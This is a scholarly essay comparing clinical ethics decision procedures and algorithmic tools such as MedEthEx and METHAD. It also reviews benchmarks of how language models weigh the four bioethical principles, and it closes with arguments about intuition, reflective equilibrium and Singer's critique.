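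The handbook does offer some answers by summarizing current opinion on typical cases, such as a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion. A clinician can use these summaries much as a casuist uses paradigm cases. The teaching sheet *'4-Box Method' for Clinical Decision-making* presents the whole method as a form of casuistry, in which one weighs the particulars of a case along a continuum of similar cases. Users of the method then have to decide which continuum the case belongs on. Jonsen and colleagues warn that the cases clinicians meet will be "more than typical".

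### Moral case deliberation

In the Netherlands, many ethicists would rather help a team think together than give it a recommendation. They use moral case deliberation, a structured conversation among nurses, doctors and other professionals, led by a trained facilitator. The participants follow roughly these steps, according to Inguaggiato, Metselaar and colleagues (2019), in *How Moral Case Deliberation Supports Good Clinical Decision Making*:

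1. They ask factual questions about the patient's condition, history and options.
2. They list the values of everyone involved, including the patient and family, who are usually not in the room, and translate the values into norms for action.
3. Each participant says what she thinks is right, which value lies behind her choice, and how that value relates to the facts.
4. They compare their answers and look for a consensus, a compromise or at least a better understanding of one another.

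The treating physician remains responsible for the decision, and reaching agreement is not the main aim.

Inguaggiato and colleagues describe a deliberation about a newborn with a rare skin disease. A tight membrane covered the baby's body and would take two to four weeks to peel off. Nurses had to change his bandages every three hours, and he cried heavily each time despite the maximum pain medication. The nurses wanted to sedate him. The physician did not want to, because a sedated baby would need a ventilator, which could cause infection, hinder the development of his lungs and keep him from interacting with people.

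The nurses and the physician both knew that sedation was risky and that the baby would suffer without it. The nurses cared most about his comfort, while the physician cared most about not interfering with his development. The nurses also saw him as seriously ill, while the physician saw him as healthier than the babies around him in intensive care because he could breathe unaided.

After talking this through, everyone agreed not to sedate him, since the condition would soon pass. The hospital also shortened the time each nurse spent caring for him, and the parents accepted the plan.

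The conversation clearly helped, because the nurses and the physician stopped arguing about whether the baby was "ill" and began discussing what each of them cared about. But it is hard to see why the short duration of the illness settled the matter. It made the pain easier to accept, but it also made sedation easier to accept, so someone who gave comfort more weight could have cited the same fact in favor of sedating him. The new shifts reduced the nurses' distress but not the baby's. The participants reached a verdict by coming to agree on which value mattered more, and the procedure did not require them to rank the values that way.

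Related procedures have the same gap in slightly different places. *The Care Dialog* describes another Dutch procedure, the Nijmegen method, in which a ward team defines the problem, analyzes the facts, develops arguments from ethical norms and then decides. The four principles usually come in at the third step. Førde and Pedersen (2011), in *CME model*, set out six steps that many Norwegian committees follow: define the ethical problem, describe the facts, give details of the people involved, identify the values, principles and laws at stake, discuss possible solutions, and conclude. A committee can complete the fourth step by making a list, but the only instruction for getting from that list to a conclusion is to discuss possible solutions.

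### Clinical pragmatism

Miller, Fins and Bacchetta (1996), in *Clinical Pragmatism*, object that a handbook with a separate chapter on each of the four topics does not explain how the topics work together in a real decision. They also think principlists and casuists are both wrong to treat the facts of a case as given and ask what a detached judge would say about it. In a hospital, the facts keep changing, and the people involved need a plan they can carry out together.

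Clinical pragmatists take their alternative from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought people should approach moral problems as scientists approach theirs. A doctor whose patient has persistent pain forms a hypothesis about the cause, tries a treatment and, if it fails, revises the hypothesis. Clinical pragmatists want her to treat a moral problem the same way. She assesses the patient's medical condition, ability to decide, values and family, along with the relevant moral and legal norms. She then agrees on the goals of care with the patient or relatives, compares possible plans by their likely consequences, carries one out, evaluates the results and changes the plan if necessary.

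Agreeing on goals may be the most useful of these steps. Miller and colleagues think many moral problems arise because people rushed this step. Specialists may keep treating one organ after another because each is treatable, without asking what the treatment is for. Or doctors may press a family to forgo resuscitation before anyone has prepared them for the patient's death. The resulting conflict can look like a clash between beneficence and autonomy, but two or three honest conversations can resolve it.

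When a conflict remains, Miller and colleagues treat principles as working hypotheses. Nobody can determine a principle's weight before examining the situation, and clinicians may use moral intuitions and sentiments as tools alongside principles, rights and rules. The final test of a plan is whether it resolves the problem satisfactorily.

Dewey distinguished what satisfies people from what is satisfactory. Miller and colleagues give the example of smoking, which many people enjoy but which turned out to cause disease and early death. People could learn from experience that smoking was not satisfactory because nearly everyone already agreed that disease and early death are bad. Experience helps less in the case of the girl with trisomy 18. Suppose surgeons operate and she lives for eight months, partly in pain and partly at home with her parents. The doctor who favored surgery may think the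 plan succeeded, and the one who opposed it may think it failed, each for the reasons they gave before the operation.

Some plans also cannot be revised. If the staff withhold nutrition and the girl dies, they may learn something for the next infant, but they can do nothing more for her. A pragmatist could reasonably prefer to operate and review the decision after a month, since that keeps more options open. But this preference already gives her chance of living more weight than the pain of the operation, and the staff were arguing about how to weigh the two.

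Clinical pragmatism gives patients a larger part than the other procedures. Miller and colleagues model the relationship between doctor and patient on Dewey's ideal of democracy, in which people who must live under a decision help to make it. Under clinical pragmatism, Cowart's doctors would have had to set the goals of his care with him once they knew he was able to decide. This might have changed his mind or theirs, but if he had still wanted to die, they would have faced the original conflict.

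### Gert, Culver and Clouser's two-step method

Miller and colleagues follow Dewey in doubting that ethics can have a rigorous decision procedure. Gert (2011) insists in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory* that a moral theory must provide one. He had developed his account of medical ethics with Charles Culver, a psychiatrist, and K. Danner Clouser, a fellow critic of principlism.

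The account starts from moral rules that prohibit causing harm, such as those against killing and lying. The basic harms are death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Everyone must always obey the rules unless a violation is justified. Preventing or relieving harm is a moral ideal, which people should encourage one another to follow but cannot follow all the time. The two-step procedure applies when someone is considering breaking a rule.

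Suppose a woman badly hurt in a car crash is about to have emergency surgery and asks her doctor whether her husband is alive. He is dead, but the doctor fears the shock of the news would endanger her and considers telling her that he is fine.

The doctor first describes the lie in terms of all its morally relevant features and nothing else. Gert provides a list of questions for identifying these features. They cover the consequences of breaking the rule, of obeying it and of any alternative, the relationship between the two people, and what the person affected wants and believes. They also ask whether the violation is intentional or only knowing, and whether the situation is an emergency of a kind that people are unlikely to plan to be in. The doctor may not count his own dislike of giving bad news. He must use features that every moral agent can understand, so he may not rely on the teachings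 of a particular religion.

Next, the doctor asks whether he would be willing for everyone to know that any violation with these features is allowed. To answer, he has to estimate what would happen if they knew. Some patients might be safer, but nobody on the way to surgery could be sure that good news about their family was true. Gert prefers this test to Kant's, which he takes to be whether one would favor everyone's *breaking* the rule in the same circumstances. A person may be willing to allow such lies without wanting every doctor to tell them. Gert's test still prevents the doctor from making an exception for himself, which Gert considers arrogant.

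The doctor uses judgment in choosing how to describe the act. "Lying to a patient to protect her health" covers countless conversations in hospitals, and public knowledge that doctors may do this would destroy a great deal of trust. "Lying for a few hours to an injured woman before emergency surgery" covers far fewer cases, and public knowledge that doctors may do that would cause much less damage. Gert would favor the fuller description, since it has to include every relevant feature. But he also admits that people with the same information can disagree about whether a situation is an emergency. The operation is plainly an emergency, but a colleague might deny that the woman's question is one, because the doctor could promise to talk to her about it afterward.

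The doctor also has to rank the harms. People who agree on the description and the likely consequences could still disagree about whether protecting a few patients from a dangerous shock is worth making many others slightly less trustful. Gert thinks nobody has even tried to defend a single correct ranking of harms such as death, pain and loss of freedom. He adds that a theory that counts only pleasure and pain has the same difficulty, because it has no generally accepted way to weigh intense pain for a few people against milder pain for many.

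Gert does not regard this as a defect. He believes that most moral questions have one correct answer, and that a theory should explain why some, such as abortion and physician-assisted suicide, do not have one. After decades on a hospital ethics committee, he thought discussions went better when members accepted that a controversial problem could have several acceptable solutions. The person in charge could then respect her colleagues' proposals and still do what she thought best. This is sensible advice for a committee, but she must choose among the acceptable solutions without guidance from the procedure.

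In uncontroversial cases, Gert writes, someone who is clear about the relevant features "will usually have the correct moral intuition" about what is acceptable. On his account, much of the value of an explicit procedure is that it prepares people to have better intuitions, though critics of principlism might have hoped it would replace intuition.

### What observers have recorded

McDougall and colleagues say that research on how ethicists and committees reason is very limited. The most direct evidence comes from Norway, where every hospital trust must have an ethics committee. For *What is happening during case deliberations in clinical ethics committees?* (2009), Pedersen, Akre and Førde watched nine of these committees discuss a written case and then interviewed the members in groups. The committees moved back and forth among principles, medical facts, similar clinical situations, the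 law and the family's perspective. Their conclusions differed and seemed to depend on members' interpretations, experience and knowledge. Committees sometimes neglected important aspects of the case. When they used a set procedure and a blackboard, their discussions tended to be more systematic and easier to follow.

A committee that lays out a case on a blackboard can see that it forgot to ask what the patient wanted, but not how much his wishes should count. The finding therefore supports using a procedure for the steps before the verdict, where most of the procedures give definite instructions.

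*Relational autonomy in the care of the vulnerable*, based on recordings of moral case deliberations in Sweden, also reports that professionals weighed considerations, discussing how to balance their own convictions about good care against the wishes of patients who wanted something else. Some groups spent most of the meeting working out what the ethical issue was. A Danish psychiatric committee leaves the final judgment to others. According to *Ethical challenges assessed in the clinical ethics Committee of Psychiatry*, its written reports always conclude with arguments both for and against a particular way of resolving the case. It is unclear how common this practice is, because Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, found little evidence on how often consultations end in a recommendation, or why.

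Clinicians may also have reached a verdict before the procedure begins. Magelssen, Pedersen and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of systematic deliberation and stakeholder presence*, collected questionnaires about 64 consultations by Norwegian committees. The committees used a systematic method in 27 of the 34 consultations that concerned a current decision about a patient. Clinicians were very satisfied with the meetings, but only 7 of 52 agreed at least somewhat that the meeting had changed their opinion. Among the 45 who gave reasons for asking for help, 27 wanted support for their own decision, and they rated the consultation's usefulness for that purpose at 4.78 out of 5. One physician wrote, "I dared to make the decisions I had planned for".

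This fits McDougall and colleagues' worry that people decide by gut feeling and find reasons afterward, but does not confirm it, because the clinicians may have planned well and needed only the courage to go ahead. The 14 who came because professionals disagreed rated the committee's help with that lower, at 3.50. The group is small, but disagreement among colleagues is where one would most want a procedure to help. Questionnaires also record only what people remember and are willing to report. *Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings*, a review of 25 empirical papers, found that most evaluations of such discussions relied on participants' own reports.

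### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Last step that its rules settle | Junctures left open | What it offers in place of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-topics method | Review all four topics in a fixed order | What a principle requires, which principle prevails, and which earlier case is most similar | Precedent, through summaries of opinion on typical cases |
| Moral case deliberation | Each participant states a choice and the value behind it | Which value prevails | Dialogue and sometimes consensus, with the final decision left to the physician |
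| Nijmegen method and Norwegian six-step model | Identify the norms at stake | What those norms require and which prevails | Discussion in a group with several professions |
| Clinical pragmatism | Assess the patient's situation and the relevant norms | What counts as a good result and which principle prevails | Negotiation with the patient or family, and revision after seeing the results |
| Gert, Culver and Clouser's two-step method | Answer the listed questions about the violation | How to describe the violation and how to rank the harms | Publicity, and acceptance that some questions have several permissible answers |

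## Rankings, numerical weights and rules learned from cases

Most clinical ethics procedures leave the people at the meeting to decide which principle prevails. Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to settle this in advance by ranking the principles, giving them numerical weights, or having a computer work out a rule from cases that people have already decided. These methods are attractive because a doctor who must follow a fixed rule can't adjust it to reach the answer she wants in a particular case.

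### Lexical ordering

Lexical ordering ranks principles the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when two words share the first. As Furlan describes it, one must completely satisfy the highest-ranked principle before considering any other. No benefit under a lower principle, however large, can make up for even a small failure under a higher one.

The bioethicist Tristram Engelhardt ranks autonomy above beneficence. This ranking gives the answer most doctors now accept when a competent woman refuses a transfusion and will die without it. But suppose a man tells the nurses that nobody may open his bag. While he is under anesthetic, a visitor's child swallows some pills that have fallen out of it, and the doctors can find out which antidote to give only by reading the label on the bottle inside. Opening the bag would serve beneficence but override the man's clear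 instruction. If autonomy must come first, the nurses have to leave the bag shut, which hardly anyone would accept.

Robert Veatch, who suspects that balancing lets prejudice influence decisions, proposes a partial ranking that puts non-consequentialist principles, such as the duty to keep a promise, before consequentialist ones, such as beneficence. The physician who promised to take her son to the library might see a stranger collapse on the way, when nobody else nearby can help. She has promised the stranger nothing, so her reason to stop is the good she could do. On Veatch's ranking, the promise comes first and she should drive on.

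Veatch could reply that everyone understands a promise like hers to have an exception for emergencies. That is plausible, but the exception is a specification of the norm about promises, and whoever adds it has already judged that the stranger's life matters more than the trip.

Someone who rejects these orderings because of the bag or the stranger is relying on an intuition. She can't have inferred from Engelhardt's ordering that the nurses should open the bag, since the ordering forbids it. A defender who dismisses her intuition as a mistake would need an argument for the ordering that is more convincing than the judgment that a child's life matters more than keeping a bag closed, and it is hard to imagine one.

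Lexical ordering also works only if people can fully satisfy the top principle. Gert and his coauthors thought no doctor could promote patients' autonomy without limit, so if the top principle includes promoting it, a surgeon would never move on to beneficence. A ranking doesn't specify what its principles require, either. The staff can't use Engelhardt's ranking in the case of the girl with trisomy 18 until they decide whether her parents' refusal counts as an exercise of autonomy.

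A hospital that wanted a ranking would also have to choose one, because philosophers rank the principles differently. Furlan writes that Gert, Culver and Clouser put nonmaleficence above their other principles, while Engelhardt puts autonomy above beneficence. The philosopher David McNaughton finds a suggestion in Ross's work that nonmaleficence is more stringent than beneficence, but he thinks that Ross's attempt to order the duties fails and that people must use discernment in each case.

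### Weighted scores

Numerical weights avoid the extreme verdicts of a lexical ordering, because a large benefit under one principle can outweigh a small failure under another. In *Towards Integrating the Principlist and Casuist Approaches to Ethical Decisions*, Kaltoft, Nielsen and colleagues propose a tool based on multi-criteria decision analysis, which compares options by scoring each one on several criteria. The ethical principles serve as the criteria, and users draw on similar cases to set the scores and weights for each patient.

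In an invented case, a competent man with gangrene in his foot refuses an amputation that would probably give him several more years. His doctors score honoring his refusal from −2 to +2 on each of three principles. Honoring it respects a clear choice (autonomy +2), deprives him of a major benefit (beneficence −2) and spares him the pain and risk of surgery (nonmaleficence +1). The doctors multiply each score by the weight of its principle and add the results. A positive total favors honoring the refusal, and a negative total favors operating.

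| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights and scores | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.4 × −2 = −0.8 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | +0.1 | Honor the refusal |
| More weight on beneficence, less on autonomy | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.5 × −2 = −1.0 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | −0.3 | Treat |
| New weights, with beneficence rescored as −1 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | +0.2 | Honor the refusal |

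Moving a tenth of the total weight from autonomy to beneficence reverses the verdict. If nonmaleficence keeps its weight of 0.3, the verdict reverses once beneficence's weight passes 0.425. Nobody could claim to know the importance of a principle that precisely. The doctors still have to judge which principle prevails, now by choosing weights.

The last row keeps the new weights but changes one score. Suppose one doctor points out that the man would spend much of the extra time in the hospital, so losing it should score −1 instead of −2. The total becomes positive again. The doctors disagree about what would benefit this man, which is the indeterminacy that specification was supposed to remove.

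Many people would object that no weights should allow surgeons to amputate a competent man's foot against his will. Giving autonomy more than half the total weight can prevent this, because a refusal that scores +2 on autonomy then prevails even when the other two principles both score −2. But for such refusals the weights then work just like Engelhardt's ordering, and whoever chose them did so to get an answer they already wanted.

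Doctors can still use the numbers to see where they disagree, as they can with the scores out of ten that McDougall and colleagues suggest. Kaltoft and colleagues offer their tool as a contribution to deliberation, which seems the right use for it, because weights that people set anew for each patient can't settle conflicts in advance.

### MedEthEx

People who can't agree on weights may still agree on verdicts, as the members of the National Commission did. Anderson, Anderson and Armen, a philosopher and two computer scientists, tried to find the rule behind such verdicts. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they objected that Ross's reliance on intuition lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing.

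Their first program, Jeremy, added up the pleasure and displeasure that each action would probably cause. They looked for something better because most ethicists think such arithmetic could justify killing one person to save five. They wanted to make decisions without intuition, but one test they used for an ethical theory was whether its verdicts agreed with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

Their medical system, MedEthEx, dealt with a single question. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. (Forcing treatment on the patient is not an option.) The user scores both actions for nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The scoring rules allow 18 possible cases, and the team trained the system on four:

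- A man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept this.
- A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumors that it is unsafe. The worker should accept this too.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he is cancer-free. The worker should try again.
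- A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed, although it could greatly improve his life. The worker should try again.

The team took these verdicts from the intuitions of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of its own ethicist. The computer then searched for conditions that fit all four. It found the rule that a worker should challenge a refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit. The same rule covered the other 14 cases.

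Anderson and colleagues note that simple weights could not express how the duties are related, and two of their training cases show why. For the man who refuses the antibiotic, accepting is 3 points better than trying again under autonomy and 4 points worse under each of the other two principles. If *a* is the weight of autonomy and *h* is the combined weight of the other two, the weights favor accepting only if 3*a* > 4*h*. For the man who refuses chemotherapy, trying again is 2 points worse under autonomy and 2 points better under each of the others, so the weights favor trying again only if *h* > *a*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, because 3*a* would have to exceed 4*a*. The learned rule instead uses a threshold, under which the worker accepts any fully autonomous refusal, however much harm will follow.

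The rule is plausible, but it depends on who supplied the verdicts. Some doctors would think that a man about to die for want of an antibiotic deserves one more conversation. If the team had asked them, the computer would have learned a different rule. The user also has to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and on the team's definition an irrational fear can make it less than fully autonomous. A doctor who wants to press the religious patient could describe the patient's faith as an irrational fear, so MedEthEx makes rationalization harder but doesn't prevent it.

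### Meier and colleagues' algorithm

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a system meant to cover a much wider range of cases. It advised on whether doctors should carry out a treatment, based on the user's answers to 20 questions, such as how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life, how likely that was, and how well a relative knew the patient's wishes. Meier and colleagues left out the principle of justice because people disagree about what makes a distribution of health care fair.

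A network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections combined the answers. One node, for example, stood for autonomy, and its value rose if the patient had the capacity to decide. The output ran from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favor), and 0.5 or higher counted as approval. To find the weights, the computer started with random sets, kept those whose outputs came closest to the verdicts it had been given, combined and altered them, and repeated the process.

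The verdicts were on 69 cases from published collections, including a casebook that Carson Strong co-wrote. Where a book suggested no solution, the team's ethicists specified what clinical ethics committees would most likely decide. These added verdicts are predictions, which could be accurate even if the committees would decide wrongly.

The team repeatedly trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. Its output matched the verdicts in 92% of the training cases but only 75% of the test cases. Among the test cases, agreement was 92% when a patient had refused treatment and 60% when the question was whether to provide futile treatment.

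METHAD initially did badly when a competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood. Its output was 0.3 to 0.6 too high in favor of treating the patient anyway. Many of the training cases had linked a large gain in life and few side effects with treating the patient. Meier and colleagues corrected this by adding variations in which autonomy was decisive. This was sensible, but they recognized the output as a mistake only because they already knew what most ethicists would say. If METHAD had given a surprising verdict in a case that divides ethicists, nobody could have told whether it was a mistake.

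*How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu 2022) makes a similar point by comparing METHAD with programs that read lung scans. Those programs can outperform radiologists because they learn from later tests that show which patients had cancer, including some the radiologists missed. METHAD learned only from people's verdicts, so at best it could match a committee. Its training cases were also fairly easy. Many more years of life clearly outweigh some short-term pain, but it is unclear whether a system that has learned this can judge three months of painful intensive care for a child with a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

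Demaree-Cotton and colleagues do see a use for METHAD's visible weights. A committee that disagreed with a recommendation could say, for instance, that beneficence should count for more in that case, and would then have to explain why. They also suggest training a system on ordinary people's judgments about a very large number of simple cases. This would replace the ethicists' intuitions with the public's, and someone would have to decide that the public was the better guide.

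Other critics worried more about the system's inputs. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, point out that many of the answers entered are subjective, so two doctors could get different recommendations for the same patient. They also think METHAD was biased toward treatment, because it had no neutral midpoint and in effect counted outcomes twice. The objection about the midpoint is fair, though Meier and colleagues intended the number METHAD produced to warn users when a case was close.

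*Automating Justice* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) calls the omission of justice a missed opportunity, since METHAD would have had to operate in an unequal health care system. The paper is right that leaving justice out does not make a recommendation neutral. But to include justice, Meier and colleagues would have had to choose a standard, such as equal access or the greatest total benefit, and METHAD's recommendations would have depended on that choice.

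### What language models do with the four principles

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will answer questions about justice without being given a theory of it. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, each with a choice between two defensible actions. All the models gave priority to justice, and they mostly treated it as dividing resources equally, with little regard for who was sickest.

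Researchers can estimate a model's priorities numerically from its decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) does this with 50 dilemmas. The models favored justice overall, but their priorities varied with who was deciding. They favored justice when a committee decided, but shifted toward beneficence when clinicians did and toward autonomy when patients did. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because a committee responsible for many patients has more reason to think about fairness than a patient choosing for herself. A committee made the decision in about 60% of the dilemmas, so the overall preference for justice may partly reflect the mix of cases.

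Written instructions can change these priorities. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that hospitals can run on their own computers. Each model answered the same questions with no ethical policy, with the American Medical Association's principles, with World Health Organization guidance on AI in health, and with a short prompt based on "first, do no harm". Other models scored the answers from 0 to 2 on each of the four principles. The scores for autonomy and justice changed most. On clinical dilemmas, the WHO guidance produced the best overall score for eight of the ten models, but it lowered the score of the small model Llama-3-8B from 1.57 to 1.25.

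The overall score weights the four principles equally, and that choice can determine which policy looks best. On the clinical dilemmas, the model Ministral-3-14B had its highest overall score with the American Medical Association's principles, but it scored slightly higher on autonomy with the WHO guidance and on nonmaleficence with the do-no-harm prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore let a hospital name the principle it cares about most. Their method rules out policies that lower any principle's score by more than 0.1 compared with having no policy, then picks the remaining policy that scores highest on the hospital's chosen principle. This is less strict than a lexical ordering, but the hospital still has to decide which principle to name.

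Someone also has to set the standard for testing how well models apply the principles. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,648 questions in *PRINCIPLISMQA*, including 1,466 open-ended ones based on cases in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. They used language models to extract key points from the journal's expert commentaries, and 12 medical experts helped check the material. Open-ended answers earned credit for each key point they covered. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 77.5 out of 100 overall.

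Hong and colleagues report that the models performed worst on beneficence. Their detailed scores show this weakness mainly in the multiple-choice questions about ethical knowledge. In the open-ended cases, o3 did slightly better on beneficence than on the other principles.

Newer models have since scored higher than o3, but even a perfect score would not show that a model weighs principles correctly. Answers earn marks mainly for covering the considerations that the commentators raised, so two answers could recommend different things and score similarly. The human graders also did not fully agree. When three clinicians independently scored a sample of answers, their reliability was 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

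Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models yes-or-no questions about 60 dilemmas without setting correct answers. On average, a pair of models gave the same answer 79% of the time. This partly reassures a doctor who worries that the advice she gets depends on which model she asks. It is much weaker evidence that the advice is right, because the models learned from overlapping bodies of human writing and may have picked up the same prejudices. A doctor using MedEthEx could read the rule and find out whose verdicts had produced it. If a language model advises her against surgery for the girl with trisomy 18, she can ask for its reasons, but she can't trace the advice to particular people and ask them why they judged as they did.

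## Whether giving more reasons removes the need for intuition

A doctor who asks a colleague, rather than a language model, for advice about the girl with trisomy 18 can keep asking why. Some bioethicists hope that full enough answers would remove the need for intuition. This hope is most attractive when considerations conflict. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning, Richardson describes a medical researcher who notices that someone is ill, but also that caring for this person would take resources from research that could help many others like him. Richardson finds it "far less plausible or satisfying" to say that the researcher simply sees what to do. He also thinks people's moral perceptions are unreliable where the technology is new, as with contracts for surrogate motherhood.

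J. K. Davis, who identified the three junctures, claims in his 2007 paper that discursive justification (giving stated reasons) does not eliminate intuition, reduce the need for it, or constrain it.

On a natural reading, some of these claims could be true while others are false. Suppose a doctor's verdict about the girl rests on ten intuitions, and after a long discussion it rests on two. Her reasons have reduced her need for intuition without eliminating it. Or suppose she still relies on about ten, but during the discussion she found that two of her original intuitions contradicted each other and had to replace one. Her reasons have then constrained her intuitions without reducing their number.

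### Where a chain of reasons ends

The usual argument that reasons cannot eliminate intuition is the regress of justification, which is far older than Davis's paper. (It is separate from Kant's regress about applying rules.) For a clinical decision, it goes like this:

1. A clinician reaches a verdict and gives a reason for it.
2. The reason supports the verdict only if it is relevant and outweighs whatever counts against the verdict.
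3. Anyone who doubts its relevance or its weight can ask for a further reason.
4. The same doubts can arise about the further reason.
5. So the chain ends in a claim that the clinician accepts without further argument, or it continues forever, or it returns to a claim she has already used.

A doctor might say that the girl's parents may refuse surgery because it would be painful and she will probably die within a year anyway. The doctor can support the factual part of this with survival figures and nurses' observations of other infants after the same operation. But a colleague might accept the facts and ask why the pain outweighs a few months at home. The doctor could answer that the girl will never understand what the pain is for. If asked why that matters, she could say that suffering is worse for someone who cannot see any purpose in it. The colleague might doubt this too, since an infant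 who cannot understand an operation cannot dread it either. At that point the doctor may have nothing to add except that she has thought about it and still believes it, in which case her belief is an intuition.

A chain of reasons is no better if it goes on forever or returns to an earlier reason. No one can state an infinite series. And a doctor argues in a circle if she says that the pain outweighs the extra months because those months would be worth little, and then says that they would be worth little because of the pain.

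One way to avoid all this would be to end the chain of reasons in something other than a moral judgment. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, recalls that R. M. Hare thought he could derive morality from "logic and the facts" alone, and so dismissed appeals to intuition as arguments from received opinion. Lenman does not share his confidence, and the girl's case suggests why. The doctor who would accept the parents' refusal and the colleague who would operate know the same facts, and neither has to contradict herself. Logic and the facts cannot settle their disagreement without a further claim about what matters.

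*Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics* (Herok 2023) rejects the common idea that ethicists treat having an intuition as evidence that it is true, but this does not avoid the regress. Herok's view is plausible as a description of the doctor, who starts from the claim that purposeless suffering is worse rather than inferring it from the fact that she has the intuition. Still, Herok grants that ethicists use the contents of their intuitions as starting premises, and in doing so the doctor accepts a moral claim that she did not infer from anything else.

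*Intuition and reason*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, compares starting points of this kind to the axioms of mathematics, which people also take for granted and can disagree about. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in ordinary geometry, but not on the surface of a sphere. The comparison makes it seem more acceptable to stop giving reasons at some point. It helps the staff less, because mathematicians can study both geometries, while the girl's case requires a single decision about the operation.

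### Reflective equilibrium

Some philosophers reply to the regress argument that moral judgments support one another, as the entries in a crossword do, rather than forming a chain in which each depends on the next. On their view, a person is justified when the whole set fits together. This is the idea behind reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her considered judgments and her principles to each other until they agree.

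Reflective equilibrium gives no special authority to first reactions. Lenman adapts a well-known experiment to explain this. Suppose all you know about him is that he belongs to the Ramblers' Association, a British walking club. Many people would then think it more likely that he is a philosopher who goes for regular country walks than that he is a philosopher. It can't be more likely, because every philosopher who goes for walks is also a philosopher. A short lesson in probability corrects most people's mistake, and Lenman regards this as an example of reflective equilibrium. But he adds that the lesson also relies on intuitions, which one hopes are more reliable than the one it corrects.

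In ethics it is often less clear which intuition is the sturdier. Imagine that the girl's doctor believes three things:

- Surgeons should repair the esophagus of an infant with Down syndrome even if her parents object.
- A child's intellectual disability is never in itself a reason to let her die.
- The parents of the girl with trisomy 18 may refuse surgery, mainly because her mental deficits will be severe.

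The second and third beliefs conflict. The doctor could give up the third and operate. She could limit the second to children who will be able to form relationships, or she could still accept the parents' refusal, but on the grounds that the girl is unlikely to survive. Any of these changes would make her beliefs consistent. The method requires one of them, but she has to judge which of her beliefs she is least willing to give up.

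Fanselow (2011) raises this as one of two problems for the method. The other is that the method relies on moral intuitions from the beginning without explaining why they are credible enough to help people choose between theories. Agreement among a person's beliefs doesn't explain this, since someone could have prejudices that agree perfectly. Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, such as impartiality, help somewhat because they exclude the judgment of a surgeon who stands to profit from an operation, but they still allow the judgment of a sincere and impartial doctor who was badly taught.

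Defenders of the method often respond by widening it, so that principles and judgments must also fit background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what moral rules are for. A wide equilibrium is harder to reach by accident. But the Stanford Encyclopedia article on theory in bioethics questions how much support these theories add, because the theories themselves presumably grew out of intuitions about cases. The doctor might adopt a theory on which self-consciousness gives a life its special value. If she finds the theory attractive mainly because it gives the right answer about infants with anencephaly, she can't then cite it as independent support for that answer.

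### Singer's reasoned ethics

Someone who holds a single moral theory has no conflicts between principles to settle. A utilitarian doctor asks only which decision would have the best results. But she has to accept the principle of utility without deriving it from a more basic moral principle, because otherwise the more basic one would be her starting point.

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2005) argues that she can accept it on better grounds than ordinary intuition. He begins with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to throw a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. But they think it is wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path, although this would also kill one person and save five. Philosophers have spent decades looking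 for a principle that would justify treating the cases differently.

Singer thinks there may be no moral difference between the two cases to find. He cites research by Joshua Greene, in which the people who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer and, in preliminary brain scans, showed more activity in areas associated with cognition. Singer infers that they felt the same emotional resistance as everyone else but overcame it by reasoning. He attributes the resistance to evolution. Our ancestors lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so humans evolved strong reactions to that kind of violence but not to killing someone by throwing a switch. Singer sees no moral importance in the fact that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other was not. Since one death is less bad than five in both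 cases, he concludes that we should push the stranger.

This leads Singer to reject reflective equilibrium, at least in its narrower form. Scientists have to fit their theories to observations because the theories are meant to explain those observations. Singer argues that a moral theory is supposed to tell people what to do, not explain why they think as they do, so the best theory could contradict all their intuitions. He suspects that many people's views on abortion, suicide and euthanasia come from growing up in societies that Christianity dominated for nearly two thousand years, and that these views persist in people who no longer believe. If he is right, some of the staff's certainties about newborns may have the same origin.

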